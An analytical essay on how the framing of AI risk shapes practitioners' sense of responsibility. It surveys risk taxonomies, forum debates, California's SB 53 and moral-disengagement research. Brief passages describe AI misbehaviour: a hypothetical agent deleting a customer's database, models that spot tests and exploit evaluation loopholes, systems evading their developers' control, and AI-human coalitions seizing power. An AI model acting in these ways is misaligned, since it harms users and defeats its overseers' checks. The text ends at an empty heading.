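# How the framing of AI risk affects which practitioners feel responsible

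## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence systems will cause harm, from a lost file to human extinction. Writers explain that harm in different ways. Some describe criminals or hostile states who deliberately misuse a system (the malicious-actor framing). Others describe an AI that acts against its makers' intentions (the rogue-system framing), or treat rare, enormous disasters as typical (the dramatic-failure framing). Still others focus on ordinary lapses of care, such as a skipped test or a warning that nobody followed up (the negligence framing).

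Some critics suspect that the way AI risk is described affects whether practitioners feel responsible for it. Practitioners are people whose job is to research, build, test, deploy or maintain AI systems. An engineer who hears mostly about terrorists, runaway machines and the end of the world may conclude that AI risk is somebody else's subject because nobody in those stories resembles her, but she may recognise her own work in a story about skipped tests.

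In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a short post on the forum LessWrong about existential risk ("x-risk"), Krueger (2023) argued that talk of "accident risk" absolves the people who develop and deploy the technology, because it makes an obvious danger sound unpredictable. He also objected to "misuse", because it brings a supervillain to mind and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He expects the people responsible to be ordinary people who should have known better and who rationalised what they did. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, similarly argued that regulation and product liability both focus on the technology and overlook the workers behind it, which "allows AI engineers to dissociate themselves from the harms they impose on others". Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, argued that when extinction scenarios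 dominate the discussion, they sideline the work of safety and system engineers.

None of these arguments rests on a measurement of what engineers feel. To test the claim, a researcher would describe the same failure in different ways to randomly assigned groups of practitioners, with the facts held constant. The researcher would then compare the groups' felt responsibility, meaning a person's sense that preventing or answering for such a harm is their job.

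### What a framing is

The standard definition of framing comes from communication research. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. His example is American news during the cold war, which presented foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral judgement and American support for the other side as the remedy.

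Entman also retells the best-known experiment on framing, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants imagined a disease that would kill 600 people and chose between two programmes to fight it. The safer programme was chosen by 72% when it was described as saving 200 people, and by 22% when it was described as leaving 400 to die.

Framing is harder to isolate in an AI failure than in this example. Saving 200 of 600 people is the same outcome as 400 dying, but "the agent went rogue" and "nobody ran the test" are different explanations, and one may be truer than the other. A fair experiment would therefore have to give every reader the same facts and vary only the emphasis. Even then, the emphasis might have no effect. Entman warns that a frame in a text does not guarantee an effect on readers, because they bring their own settled ideas to it. An engineer who has dealt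 with outages for twenty years may still blame a missing test, whichever version she reads.

### One failure, told four ways

Suppose an engineer works for a firm that keeps records for other businesses. She asks an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to remove duplicate entries from the live database, and gives it the credentials. She skips the test on a copy to save a day. The agent deletes all of one customer's records.

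| Framing | How a report might run | Whom the reader looks to | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious-actor | An AI agent wiped a customer's records overnight. Imagine what a criminal could do with it. | Hackers and saboteurs | Policing, and defences against outsiders |
| Rogue-system | An AI agent that was supposed to tidy a database destroyed records instead. | The agent, and perhaps the scientists who trained it | Research into making AI follow its makers' intentions |
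| Dramatic-failure | Today one customer lost its records. Next time the agent may be running a power grid. | Governments and the heads of large laboratories | Limits on the most powerful systems |
| Negligence | A firm let an untested agent loose on its live database, and a customer lost its records. | The engineer, her reviewer, the manager who set the deadline | A test copy, narrower permissions, backups |

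The malicious-actor version fits worst because no malicious person was involved, so the report has to refer to a hypothetical one. If an experimenter added a real hacker, the event itself would change, and readers would be right to blame the hacker. The negligence version also leaves things out. The agent may have ignored a clear instruction, or it might have passed the test and deleted the records anyway.

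The harm can also be framed as structural, meaning that it comes from incentives and competition more than from any one person's act. In this version, the firm's customers reward speed, and anyone in the engineer's job would have skipped the test. Krueger thinks most existential risk from AI is structural, which complicates his complaint. In a comment on Krueger's post, Rohin Shah pointed out that "accident" often does ascribe blame when a product fails, as with Boeing and the 737 MAX, while "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger conceded that this was a good point. He worried that if the structural account were dropped, people would think developers need only be more careful, and would overlook the pressures that discourage care.

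Readers can also supply their own framing. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in invented cases, one of which involved an AI system that deleted a business's data. Everyone who judged that case read the same account. Jurors gave part of the fault to the AI system itself in 37.1% of the usable answers. One juror put the system's share at 65%, because it had deleted important data "without checking with anyone first". Another put it at 35% and added that the system could delete files only if the deployer (the organisation that puts a system to use) had allowed it to.

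### Five kinds of responsibility

"Who was responsible?" can mean at least five things in the database case. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) sets out four of them, adapted from a scheme by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

A person is causally responsible for a harm if she was a cause of it, though not necessarily the only or the main one. The engineer clearly was, and so were the people who built the agent. A person has role responsibility if preventing the harm was her job, which for the engineer depends on whether she was supposed to run the test. A person is morally responsible, in the sense of deserving blame, only if she could have acted otherwise, was in a position to foresee the result, and fell short of the care that people owe one another. Legal liability means owing compensation or facing punishment. Felt responsibility, the fifth kind,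 lies outside the scheme, although Porter and colleagues discuss a related character trait, the readiness to take on unassigned duties.

One of the five can easily apply without another. If a colleague had assured the engineer that the credentials opened only a practice copy, she would still have caused the deletion, but few people would blame her for it. Even so, cause and blame are easily confused. Porter and colleagues cite NHS England guidance that tells patient-safety investigators to avoid the word "cause" altogether because readers associate it so strongly with blame.

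Separate rules decide who must pay for harm. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that a person or firm can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the harm. The usual case is an employer who pays for an employee's carelessness. Courts have generally held organisations responsible for what their computer systems do, whether the error began with a person or with the machine; *Rethinking Autonomy* (2025) gives the example of *Moffatt v Air Canada*. The European Union goes further for AI products released from 9 December 2026 by applying strict liability, which means the victim need not prove that anybody was careless. So the firm may well owe the customer money, whatever its engineer did or felt.

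Blame can also fall on one person when many contributed to the harm. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Porter and colleagues write that the safety driver had been negligent, but that she alone carried criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures at the company.

Feeling is the least studied of the five, and researchers sometimes measure a sense of ownership instead. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had worked with the chatbot considered 44.6% of their submitted code their own, against 80.8% among students without AI help. That is a large difference in ownership, but weak evidence about responsibility. Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, distinguishes ownership from responsibility with an invented example: a model writes a division by zero, a developer approves it without reading closely,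 and a student cannot enrol at a university. Who wrote the line, who should have caught it and who must restore the service are separate questions. Camargo also reports a study of 30 people by Seo, Deldari and Mentis in which participants felt the code was less theirs as the AI contributed more, while their willingness to accept accountability for it stayed comparatively stable.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes backward-looking responsibility, which concerns who was at fault, from forward-looking responsibility, which concerns what a person ought to do. The claim about framing is mostly of interest for forward-looking responsibility, because feeling guilty after the deletion doesn't help the customer.

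### The ladder of fault

Lawyers grade fault largely by what was in a person's mind. The *Model Penal Code*, a model for American criminal statutes, has four grades, which run from most to least culpable in Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*. Beneath them is the pure accident, which involves no fault. A driver who hits a pedestrian could stand on any rung:

- Purpose: he wants to hurt the pedestrian and steers at her.
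- Knowledge: he is fleeing the police and drives through a crowd. He has no wish to hurt anyone but is practically certain that he will.
- Recklessness: he speeds past a school at closing time, aware that a child may run out, and takes the chance.
- Negligence: his brakes have been grinding for months. It never occurs to him that they might fail, though it would have occurred to any careful driver.
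- Pure accident: he is driving slowly in a sound car when he has the first seizure of his life.

The code requires a gross departure from reasonable care for criminal negligence. Civil law generally requires less. Choi explains that the usual standard is what a reasonably prudent person would have done, and that ignorance of a commonly used technique is no excuse. A civil negligence claim also requires an injury. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but can't be sued for negligence, and an engineer who skips the test and causes no injury is in much the same position.

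How culpable our engineer is depends partly on whether she saw the risk when she skipped the test. If she thought the agent might delete something and went ahead anyway, she was reckless, assuming that saving a day did not justify the risk. If the danger never occurred to her but would have occurred to a careful engineer, she was negligent.

This makes it harder to get practitioners to feel responsible by talking about negligence. A negligent person did not notice the risk, so she will not remember ignoring it. Rob Bensinger made a similar point under Krueger's post after another reader proposed "recklessness" as a better word than "accident". He wrote that a machine-learning researcher is likely to think "I don't feel 'reckless' at my day job" and consider the matter closed. Steven Byrnes doubted that "accident" sounds innocent. He said that people get blamed for accidents all the time,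 and that the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant, assigned plenty of blame despite having "accident" in its name. Krueger answered that he objected mainly to treating "accident" and "misuse" as the only options. The thread could not settle whether "accident" sounds innocent to the people who build AI, which would take an experiment to find out.

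### Judging others and judging oneself

In most of the available experiments, people judge somebody else's responsibility. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, at least separated the meanings of the word. In two experiments with 200 people each, they described bail decisions and asked separately about eight notions of responsibility, such as whether protecting the defendant's rights was the agent's task, and whether the agent should be blamed for violating them. The answers fell into two clusters, one about present and future duties and the other about causes, blame and liability. Participants blamed AI and human agents to a similar degree but assigned the duties much more to humans, a difference that a single question about "responsibility" would have obscured.

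Other surveys use a single question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate how responsible various actors were for addressing each of 24 risks, and defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence. Developers of general-purpose AI received the highest ratings. However, the developers in that survey are organisations, so an engineer who works for one could agree with every rating without feeling personally responsible.

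The studies also measure blame differently. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) has people rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system, so one party can rise only if another falls. Nguyen and colleagues had jurors divide 100 points of fault, then told them that an AI system cannot legally bear any. Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 moved at least part of its share to the user or the victim, although the deployer could have taken all of it. Under a more lenient measure, which allows everyone's share to grow in proportion, the figure was 26 of 95. Ruling out blame for the AI therefore does not automatically shift that blame to its makers. The list of parties to blame did not include an individual engineer.

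Holding one party responsible need not make another feel less responsible. *Examining the Use and Impact of an AI Code Assistant* (2024) surveyed users of a workplace coding tool about keeping copyrighted material out of their code. Of the respondents, 89.2% felt that they were responsible for this and 96.2% felt that the assistant was, so most evidently saw no conflict between the two. The survey is close to the right kind of measurement because respondents answered about their own work, but it did not compare framings.

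### What would support the claim, and what would count against it

If the claim is right, the database experiment should come out roughly as follows.

- Practitioners who read the negligence version should feel more strongly that preventing such losses is part of their own job than those who read about villains, rogue agents or catastrophes.
- The gap should be widest among people who grant permissions, write tests and approve releases. A security specialist may feel addressed by the malicious-actor version already, and a researcher who trains models by the rogue-system version.
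- It should appear when people answer about their own current work, and not only when they judge the invented engineer.

Equal answers across the groups would count against the claim if the study was large enough to detect a modest difference. So would a backlash, in which people who read the negligence version decide that the engineer was careless and become more confident that they themselves are not. The rogue-system version might also raise felt responsibility the most, since somebody trained the agent that misbehaved, and this too would count against the claim. If the negligence version only made practitioners judge the engineer more harshly, that would not support the claim, which is about their own sense of responsibility.

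A survey in which people who talk about negligence also feel more responsible would only weakly support the claim, because people who already feel responsible may prefer to talk that way.

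## Whom do the main classifications of AI risk hold responsible?

Experts usually explain AI risk by dividing it into kinds. Most of their classifications include criminals and AI systems that escape control, but are less clear about the engineer who skips a test. Some hold her mainly responsible, in a category called "accidents", while others attribute the harm to a malfunctioning machine or a competitive market rather than to her.

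### Two readings of "accident"

In 2017 some people who worried about extreme risks from AI wanted a name for them that other researchers would take more seriously. One idea was to talk about preventing "AI accidents", as car engineers talk about preventing car accidents. The term could cover anything from a self-driving car crash to a superhuman machine with a badly chosen goal, and it made clear that nobody had to intend the harm. It also implied that designers were responsible, since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper, had defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. Critics objected that "accident" suggests a one-off departure from normal operation, whereas they were worried about systems that do harm by working exactly as specified.

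By 2019, people usually divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, complained that both categories cover only the last step before the harm. Someone who thinks in terms of misuse tries to change a malicious person's motives or deny that person access to the technology, while someone who thinks in terms of accidents tries to make an engineer more patient, competent or cautious. Their account of accidents therefore centers on carelessness and treats the engineer as the person to correct.

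They wanted to add a structural perspective, which assumes that in many situations the risk would stay much the same if any one person behaved differently. Their example is the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched it off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

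The same facts support a story about a faulty machine, reckless engineers or a department afraid of closure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe prefer the last because better engineers might have helped but would still have worked under the same pressure. They do not claim that the pressure left anyone without a choice. An engineer elsewhere could read their account as a warning about her own shortcuts or as an excuse for them.

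### Krueger's objection and the replies

Four years later Krueger made nearly the opposite complaint, that "accident" lets the engineer off.

Krueger expects companies to deploy AI negligently because he regards that as the default for any unregulated technology with large externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. He thinks the people involved do not want a disaster but are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves. "A known side-effect is not an accident," he wrote in the comments. In his view, neither good intentions nor a failure to predict exactly how the system would go wrong excuses them. On the ladder of fault, he is describing recklessness and negligence, which a choice between "accident" and "misuse" seems to leave out.

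Whether the "accident" category holds anyone responsible depends on how people understand the word. John Wentworth commented that he usually takes "accident" to mean a painfully obvious risk that nobody actually mitigated, as in industry. Olivier Coutu said that people in road safety are abandoning the word because it suggests that nobody is to blame, and compared it to a child's excuse for breaking a vase. Steven Byrnes thought the vase example showed the opposite, because parents who answer that the child should have been more careful accept that it was an accident and still blame the child.

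Byrnes also defended the distinction itself, whatever its name. If an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at most intellectual work, kills everyone, the people who switched it on may or may not have intended that. He wrote that newcomers tend to assume they did, even after he has told them 25 times that he means the unintended case. If writers stopped drawing the distinction, these newcomers would keep imagining the supervillain whom Krueger wants to get rid of.

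Rob Bensinger's test was whether the developers intended the bad outcome. If a would-be dictator lost control of his AI, Bensinger would call it an "accident", because what the man wanted made no difference to what happened. He also thought arguments about developers' states of mind would distract people from the properties of the AI. His own objection to the word "accident" was that it sounds minor, as if someone had broken a plate.

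Byrnes then asked whether Krueger would still object if "AI accidents" were replaced, in any text, with "incidents that the people who ran the AGI code did not specifically want". Krueger would, partly because the new phrase assumes that there is such a thing as *the* AGI code, which leaves out many of the possible risks. Byrnes himself described a war in which each side's AI does what its generals ask and humanity dies in the crossfire. By his own definitions this is neither an accident nor misuse, and he agreed that the two words are a poor pair of categories for extinction risk.

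Krueger's position is awkward because he blames negligence for a risk that he considers mostly structural. The two explanations are compatible, since pressure often makes people careless, but they can have different effects on someone like the engineer whose agent deleted a customer's records. If her manager tells her that she was negligent, she knows to run the test next time. But her firm's customers reward speed, so she may run the test and lose the contract to a firm that doesn't. If he tells her instead that the cause was structural, she has a fair account of her situation but no particular reason to run the test.

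### Classifications that make room for carelessness

In June 2023 two groups of researchers published classifications of AI risk that went beyond accidents and misuse. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in *TASRA*, sorted harms to society by accountability. They distinguished six types, based on whose actions led to the risk, whether those people acted as a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately.

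| Type | Example | Who could answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many firms interacted and took over $1 trillion off American shares in minutes | No single institution |
| Bigger than expected | A company generates hate speech to train a filter, and the collection leaks | The company that made it |
| Worse than expected | An email assistant gets more approval when it makes users nervous, and gradually teaches a population to distrust one another | The company, which measured use and not benefit |
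| Wilful indifference | A company profits from an automated system that harms its users, and puts off employees who complain | The company's leaders |
| Criminal weaponisation | Someone adapts a delivery drone to carry explosives | The criminal |
| State weaponisation | A government uses armed drones for mass killing | The government |

The scheme has no type for negligence. It places carelessness among harms that were bigger or worse than expected, where developers mean well but fail to foresee something. In the email story, the creators end up wishing they had asked users how they felt about their email, which is a clear case of a missing check. But calling a harm bigger or worse than expected means only that it surprised the developers, and leaves open whether they should have foreseen it.

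Wilful indifference is closer to recklessness. Critch and Russell illustrate it with a fictional but plausible story in which some employees feel responsible but change nothing. They complain that the company has too few checks, and one of them brings in outside auditors. The auditors cannot make sense of the system and find no fault, and the company carries on.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives carelessness much more attention. Alongside malicious use, an AI race and rogue AIs, it lists "organizational risks", which include weak safety culture, suppressed concerns and leaks. Its best example for engineers comes from OpenAI, where researchers cleaning up code accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, the score that training pushes a model to increase. The model was supposed to learn to write helpful, uplifting text, but overnight, with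 nobody there to stop it, it learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. The cause was the kind of mistake most programmers have made, not malice or a scheming AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that competition does not explain every disaster. The space race had largely faded when the Challenger shuttle exploded in 1986, and they blame "organizational negligence" and errors of judgement. The example shows that an organisation can be careless without a foreign rival, although it can still have deadlines. They consider accidents in complex systems inevitable, and they look to the organisation for remedies such as audits, several layers of defence and better information security, rather than blaming individual engineers. An employee could reasonably conclude that safety is management's job.

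### Misuse, misalignment and mistakes

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposed to stop distinguishing misuse from misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims or uses means that its developers or users did not intend. He argued that as AI systems become agents, a person who misuses one will mostly tell it to do something by itself. After that first instruction, events look much the same as if the AI had started on its own. The defences also overlap, since a company that monitors its AI for bad behaviour needs much of the equipment it would use to monitor its customers, and looking for an AI that will suddenly change its behaviour resembles looking for a back door that somebody planted.

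Ngo thinks that policy depends more on who is acting, and on what scale. If terrorists are the most likely makers of AI-designed bioweapons, there is a case for keeping powerful models closed. If states are, they will have the models anyway, and open release might help the defenders. He prefers to speak of "misaligned coalitions", meaning groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately, and he says that it usually doesn't matter which members are in charge. This may be a sensible way to plan a defence, but it is less useful for assigning responsibility, which depends on who decided what. It also leaves out careless engineers, who aren't trying to grab power.

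Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) kept the distinction. Its first author, Rohin Shah, had commented on Krueger's post. The paper distinguishes misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, while in a mistake it does not know that it is causing harm. For example, an agent that runs a power grid may overload a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment and sets mistakes aside, largely because the researchers expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to control them. This assumes that somebody runs the tests, and the negligence framing is about cases where nobody does.

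Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), centre their account on that ordinary engineering. They treat AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, as they have with earlier general-purpose technologies, and they consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They hold developers and deployers mainly responsible for preventing accidents. Against misuse, they favour relying mainly on defences outside the model, such as email filters that catch fraudulent messages, because a model asked to write a persuasive email often has no information about the email's purpose. This extends responsibility to many practitioners who will never train a large model, including those at the firm with the database.

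Ordinary diligence is not always enough, though. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. An engineer could run every required test and still miss a dangerous capability. In that case the rogue-system framing would be at least partly right, and it would be unfair to call her negligent.

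Bengio and colleagues divide the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and put both unreliability and loss of control under malfunctions. The word "malfunction" directs attention to the machine rather than to the people who built it or those who decided it was ready. A later chapter on managing risk covers developers' conduct. The 2026 edition also concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, privacy and copyright, which the previous edition had covered. This narrower scope made the work more manageable and left the broader concerns to other bodies, but it also removed several of the harms that an ordinary developer is most likely to cause.

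Academic writing on extinction focuses more heavily on the AI itself. *AI Going Rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that humanlike and speculative depictions of AI prevailed, while work on infrastructure, politics, human agency and the power of large technology companies was scarce. The search terms included "rogue AI" and variants of "uncontrollable AI", which would tend to favour such papers, but also neutral terms such as "human extinction". The search dates from September 2024, so newer work may differ.

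### Who is responsible under the rules

Classifications like these now appear in law. California's legislature passed a strict AI safety bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed, and a milder one, SB 53, in 2025. According to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, SB 53 was the first law of its kind in the United States, effective 1 January 2026.

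The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute to a very large harm in a single incident. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

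- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

"Foreseeable" is a term from negligence law, and the definition begins with the developer's conduct, but the rest reads more like a combination of the malicious-actor, rogue-system and dramatic-failure framings. Suppose a model miscalculates drug doses for doctors who check its work, and 60 patients die in one incident. The death toll is high enough, but the incident would not count as a catastrophic risk under the law because it meets none of the three conditions.

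The legislature noted in its findings that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but the law does not create a general duty of care. Instead, it requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If the company skips a test it promised in its framework, the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million without having to show an injury, as a negligence claim would require. The company is liable for the penalty, not the engineer who skipped the test.

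SB 53 also protects some employees more than others. Its whistleblower protections apply to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes a death. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on what happens to their reports. Other employees keep their existing right under California's labour code to report violations, but SB 53 gives them no new protection for reporting a danger that involves no violation.

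An engineer outside the safety team might take this definition as confirmation that catastrophic risk is someone else's job. It could also lead her to see the risk as part of her own job, because she would have to show that it is to get the protection. Both are guesses about how employees would interpret the law, and they may not read it.

Developers can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its list of major risks resembles California's, with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but adds harmful manipulation. But companies that sign its safety chapter also agree to define responsibility for these risks at all levels of the organisation. A board committee, for instance, oversees them. The executives who run the activities that create the risks, such as the head of research or product, must take responsibility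 for them and assign parts of that responsibility to the managers below them. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work, and internal or external auditors check it.

On paper, the European arrangement makes it harder for people who build and ship products to leave the risk to a safety team. But the roles it names are for managers, so an engineer's responsibility depends on what her manager delegates to her. Neither set of rules would cover the engineer in the database case, because both apply to developers of the most powerful models and her firm only used an agent that someone else had built.

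## How do people come to feel that a harm is not theirs?

The engineer whose agent deleted a customer's records could admit that she caused the loss and still feel that she was not really responsible for it, because her manager set the deadline and a colleague was supposed to review the change. Researchers studied this kind of reasoning long before AI agents existed, mostly in people who obeyed cruel orders, failed to report an emergency or worked for a government that made a disastrous mistake.

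### Orders, groups and soft words

People usually keep to their moral standards because they expect to condemn themselves if they don't. Bandura argues in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999) that this check works only when something activates it, and that people can switch it off for one kind of act while keeping the standard for everything else. He calls this moral disengagement. People can do it by redescribing the act, playing down their own part in it, ignoring its consequences, or blaming or degrading the victim.

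People can play down their part in a harm by assigning the responsibility to a superior. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter ordered participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, and told them that he took full responsibility. More participants obeyed to the end when the authority was closer and more legitimate. Bandura points out that real bosses seldom accept responsibility so openly. They hint at what they want and avoid asking questions whose answers might incriminate them. The best obedient employees, he writes, feel a strong duty to their superiors but no responsibility for the harm they themselves cause. An engineer, for example, can take great pride in never missing a deadline without feeling responsible for harm the work causes.

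People can also spread responsibility across a group. In a 1975 experiment by Bandura and two colleagues, participants acted as supervisors and chose how strong a shock to give people who performed badly at a task, although no one actually received a shock. They chose stronger shocks when the group set the level jointly than when each supervisor set it alone. Bandura thinks that dividing up a job has a similar effect, because people concentrate on doing their own piece efficiently and stop thinking about what the whole job is for. He quotes a prison guard who said "I never pulled the trigger" about his part in 126 executions, which was to strap down the prisoners' legs.

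Softer words also make harmful conduct easier. Bandura cites an experiment in which people behaved much more cruelly when aggressive acts had an inoffensive name. He gives examples from industry, such as "energetic disassembly" for an explosion at a nuclear plant. He also criticizes sentences that name no actor or make an object the actor. One driver told the police that a telephone pole was approaching and struck his car as he tried to swerve out of its way. "The agent deleted the records" has the same grammar, although the agent, unlike the pole, did carry out the action.

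Most of this evidence concerns people who believed they were hurting somebody. An engineer who skips a test may have no victim in mind, so she may need these excuses only afterwards. Feeling responsible also doesn't guarantee good conduct. Bandura cites a 1970 study in which even a strong sense of personal responsibility did little to restrain people who could not see the harm they inflicted. Software developers seldom meet the people they harm, such as those whose records they lose.

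### Other people who could have acted

The presence of others can stop people from acting even when nobody gives orders or wishes any harm. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put each student alone in a room to discuss college life with others over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. In one, a young man who had mentioned being prone to seizures began to choke and beg for help.

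Among students who thought that only they could hear a fellow student having a seizure, 85% went for help before his microphone cut out. The figure was 62% with one other listener and 31% with four others. The comparison included only 52 students, but the drop is steep. Darley and Latané suggest that when others were listening, each student felt less responsible for helping and expected less blame for not helping. Each could also assume that somebody else had already gone for help.

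"Bystander Intervention in Emergencies" (Darley and Latané, 1968) gives a formula for the chance that at least one person helps: 1 − (1 − *P*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is the number of bystanders and *P* is the chance that any one of them acts. With the paper's figures, the chance of help before the victim's microphone cut out is 85% with one bystander, 86% with two and 84% with five. Five bystanders were about as likely as one to provide help, and they were slower. If reviewers of a software change behave the same way, a company that goes from one reviewer to five gains almost nothing.

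The students did not notice this effect. Those who believed others were listening said afterwards that it had not changed what they did. Many who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked anxiously whether the victim was all right. A questionnaire on social responsibility did not predict who would help. So a survey that asks engineers whether they feel responsible could miss the effect. However, the researchers measured how fast people acted and only inferred that a weaker feeling of responsibility had slowed them down. The students also had no way to talk to one another, whereas an engineer can ask her colleague whether he ran the test.

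### Many hands

Bystanders did not cause the seizure, but in an organisation many people contribute to the harm itself. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for them. Thompson preferred to ask what each person had caused and whether that person had acted willingly, and he rejected the usual solutions of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone together.

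Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, added that people in this situation are less likely to see their own share of the responsibility, and that others are less likely to hold them to it. The way the failure is described can make this better or worse. His example is the 2010 explosion of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed 11 workers. Investigators who ask who caused the environmental damage may find no individual who did, but they are more likely to find one if they ask who failed to take the usual safety precautions while drilling the well. He criticises the official report on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for blaming a "failure of imagination" and complaining that "information was not shared" without making clear who should have shared it.

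This is the best theoretical support for the negligence framing, but Thompson explains how investigators can find responsible people. He offers no evidence that those people come to see themselves as responsible. He also concedes that a large disaster does more damage than all its contributors together could reasonably answer for. An engineer who accepts her full share may therefore be right to feel that most of the harm is not hers.

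AI products often involve many companies as well as many employees. The firm with the database may have bought its agent from a company that built it on another company's model, which was trained on data from yet another. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that because nobody planned these supply chains as a whole, participants have come to assume that they have very little responsibility, which suits the most powerful of them.

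### Bugs, scapegoats and small print

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a computerized society. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, reconsiders them for machine learning.

- **Many hands:** a product combines the work of several teams, outside suppliers and hardware makers, so nobody can easily say whose part failed.
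- **Bugs:** developers treat errors as a natural hazard of programming, and so as nobody's fault.
- **The computer as scapegoat:** once people have blamed the computer, they underestimate what humans contributed.
- **Ownership without liability:** companies keep the rights to their software but use the licence terms to refuse responsibility for what it does.

Being able to blame "bugs" is especially useful to an engineer who has skipped a test. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program for detecting skin cancer that should be right 94% of the time. If it achieves that, its developers can call every missed cancer an expected error. If it does much worse, they can call the shortfall a bug even when the real cause was carelessness. Some errors in machine learning are unavoidable, which makes the excuse more plausible than it was in 1996. But better debugging tools can make an error that everyone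 considered inevitable look sloppy or negligent. Whether the engineer feels at fault may therefore depend on which errors other engineers currently think a competent person can prevent.

Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet plays a part in the death but intends nothing. An AI agent is a harder case because it chooses between actions in ways its user may not expect, and the philosopher Andreas Matthias built an argument on that difference in 2004. People hold a manufacturer responsible for a machine because the manufacturer can predict and control what it does. If the machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, the manufacturer may be unable to do either. Matthias called the result a responsibility gap, since it would be unfair to blame the manufacturer and pointless to blame the machine.

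*What's my role?* cites one writer who sees an advantage in leaving the gap open, because it spares individuals unfair blame, but it also reports the suspicion that people can use the uncertainty to avoid responsibility. Thompson argues that not knowing which drilling crew would neglect which procedure does not excuse an executive, because a competent one expects such lapses and takes precautions. Similarly, the engineer could have predicted that an agent with her credentials might delete some records, even though she could not have predicted which ones.

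The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a human operator who takes the blame for a system she had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and the operator similarly absorbs blame that might otherwise fall on the technology and its makers. The safety driver in the Uber crash is an obvious candidate, though not a blameless one. The people who designed the system may take the operator's guilt as proof of their own innocence, and so not feel responsible for the harm.

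### Can there be nobody to blame?

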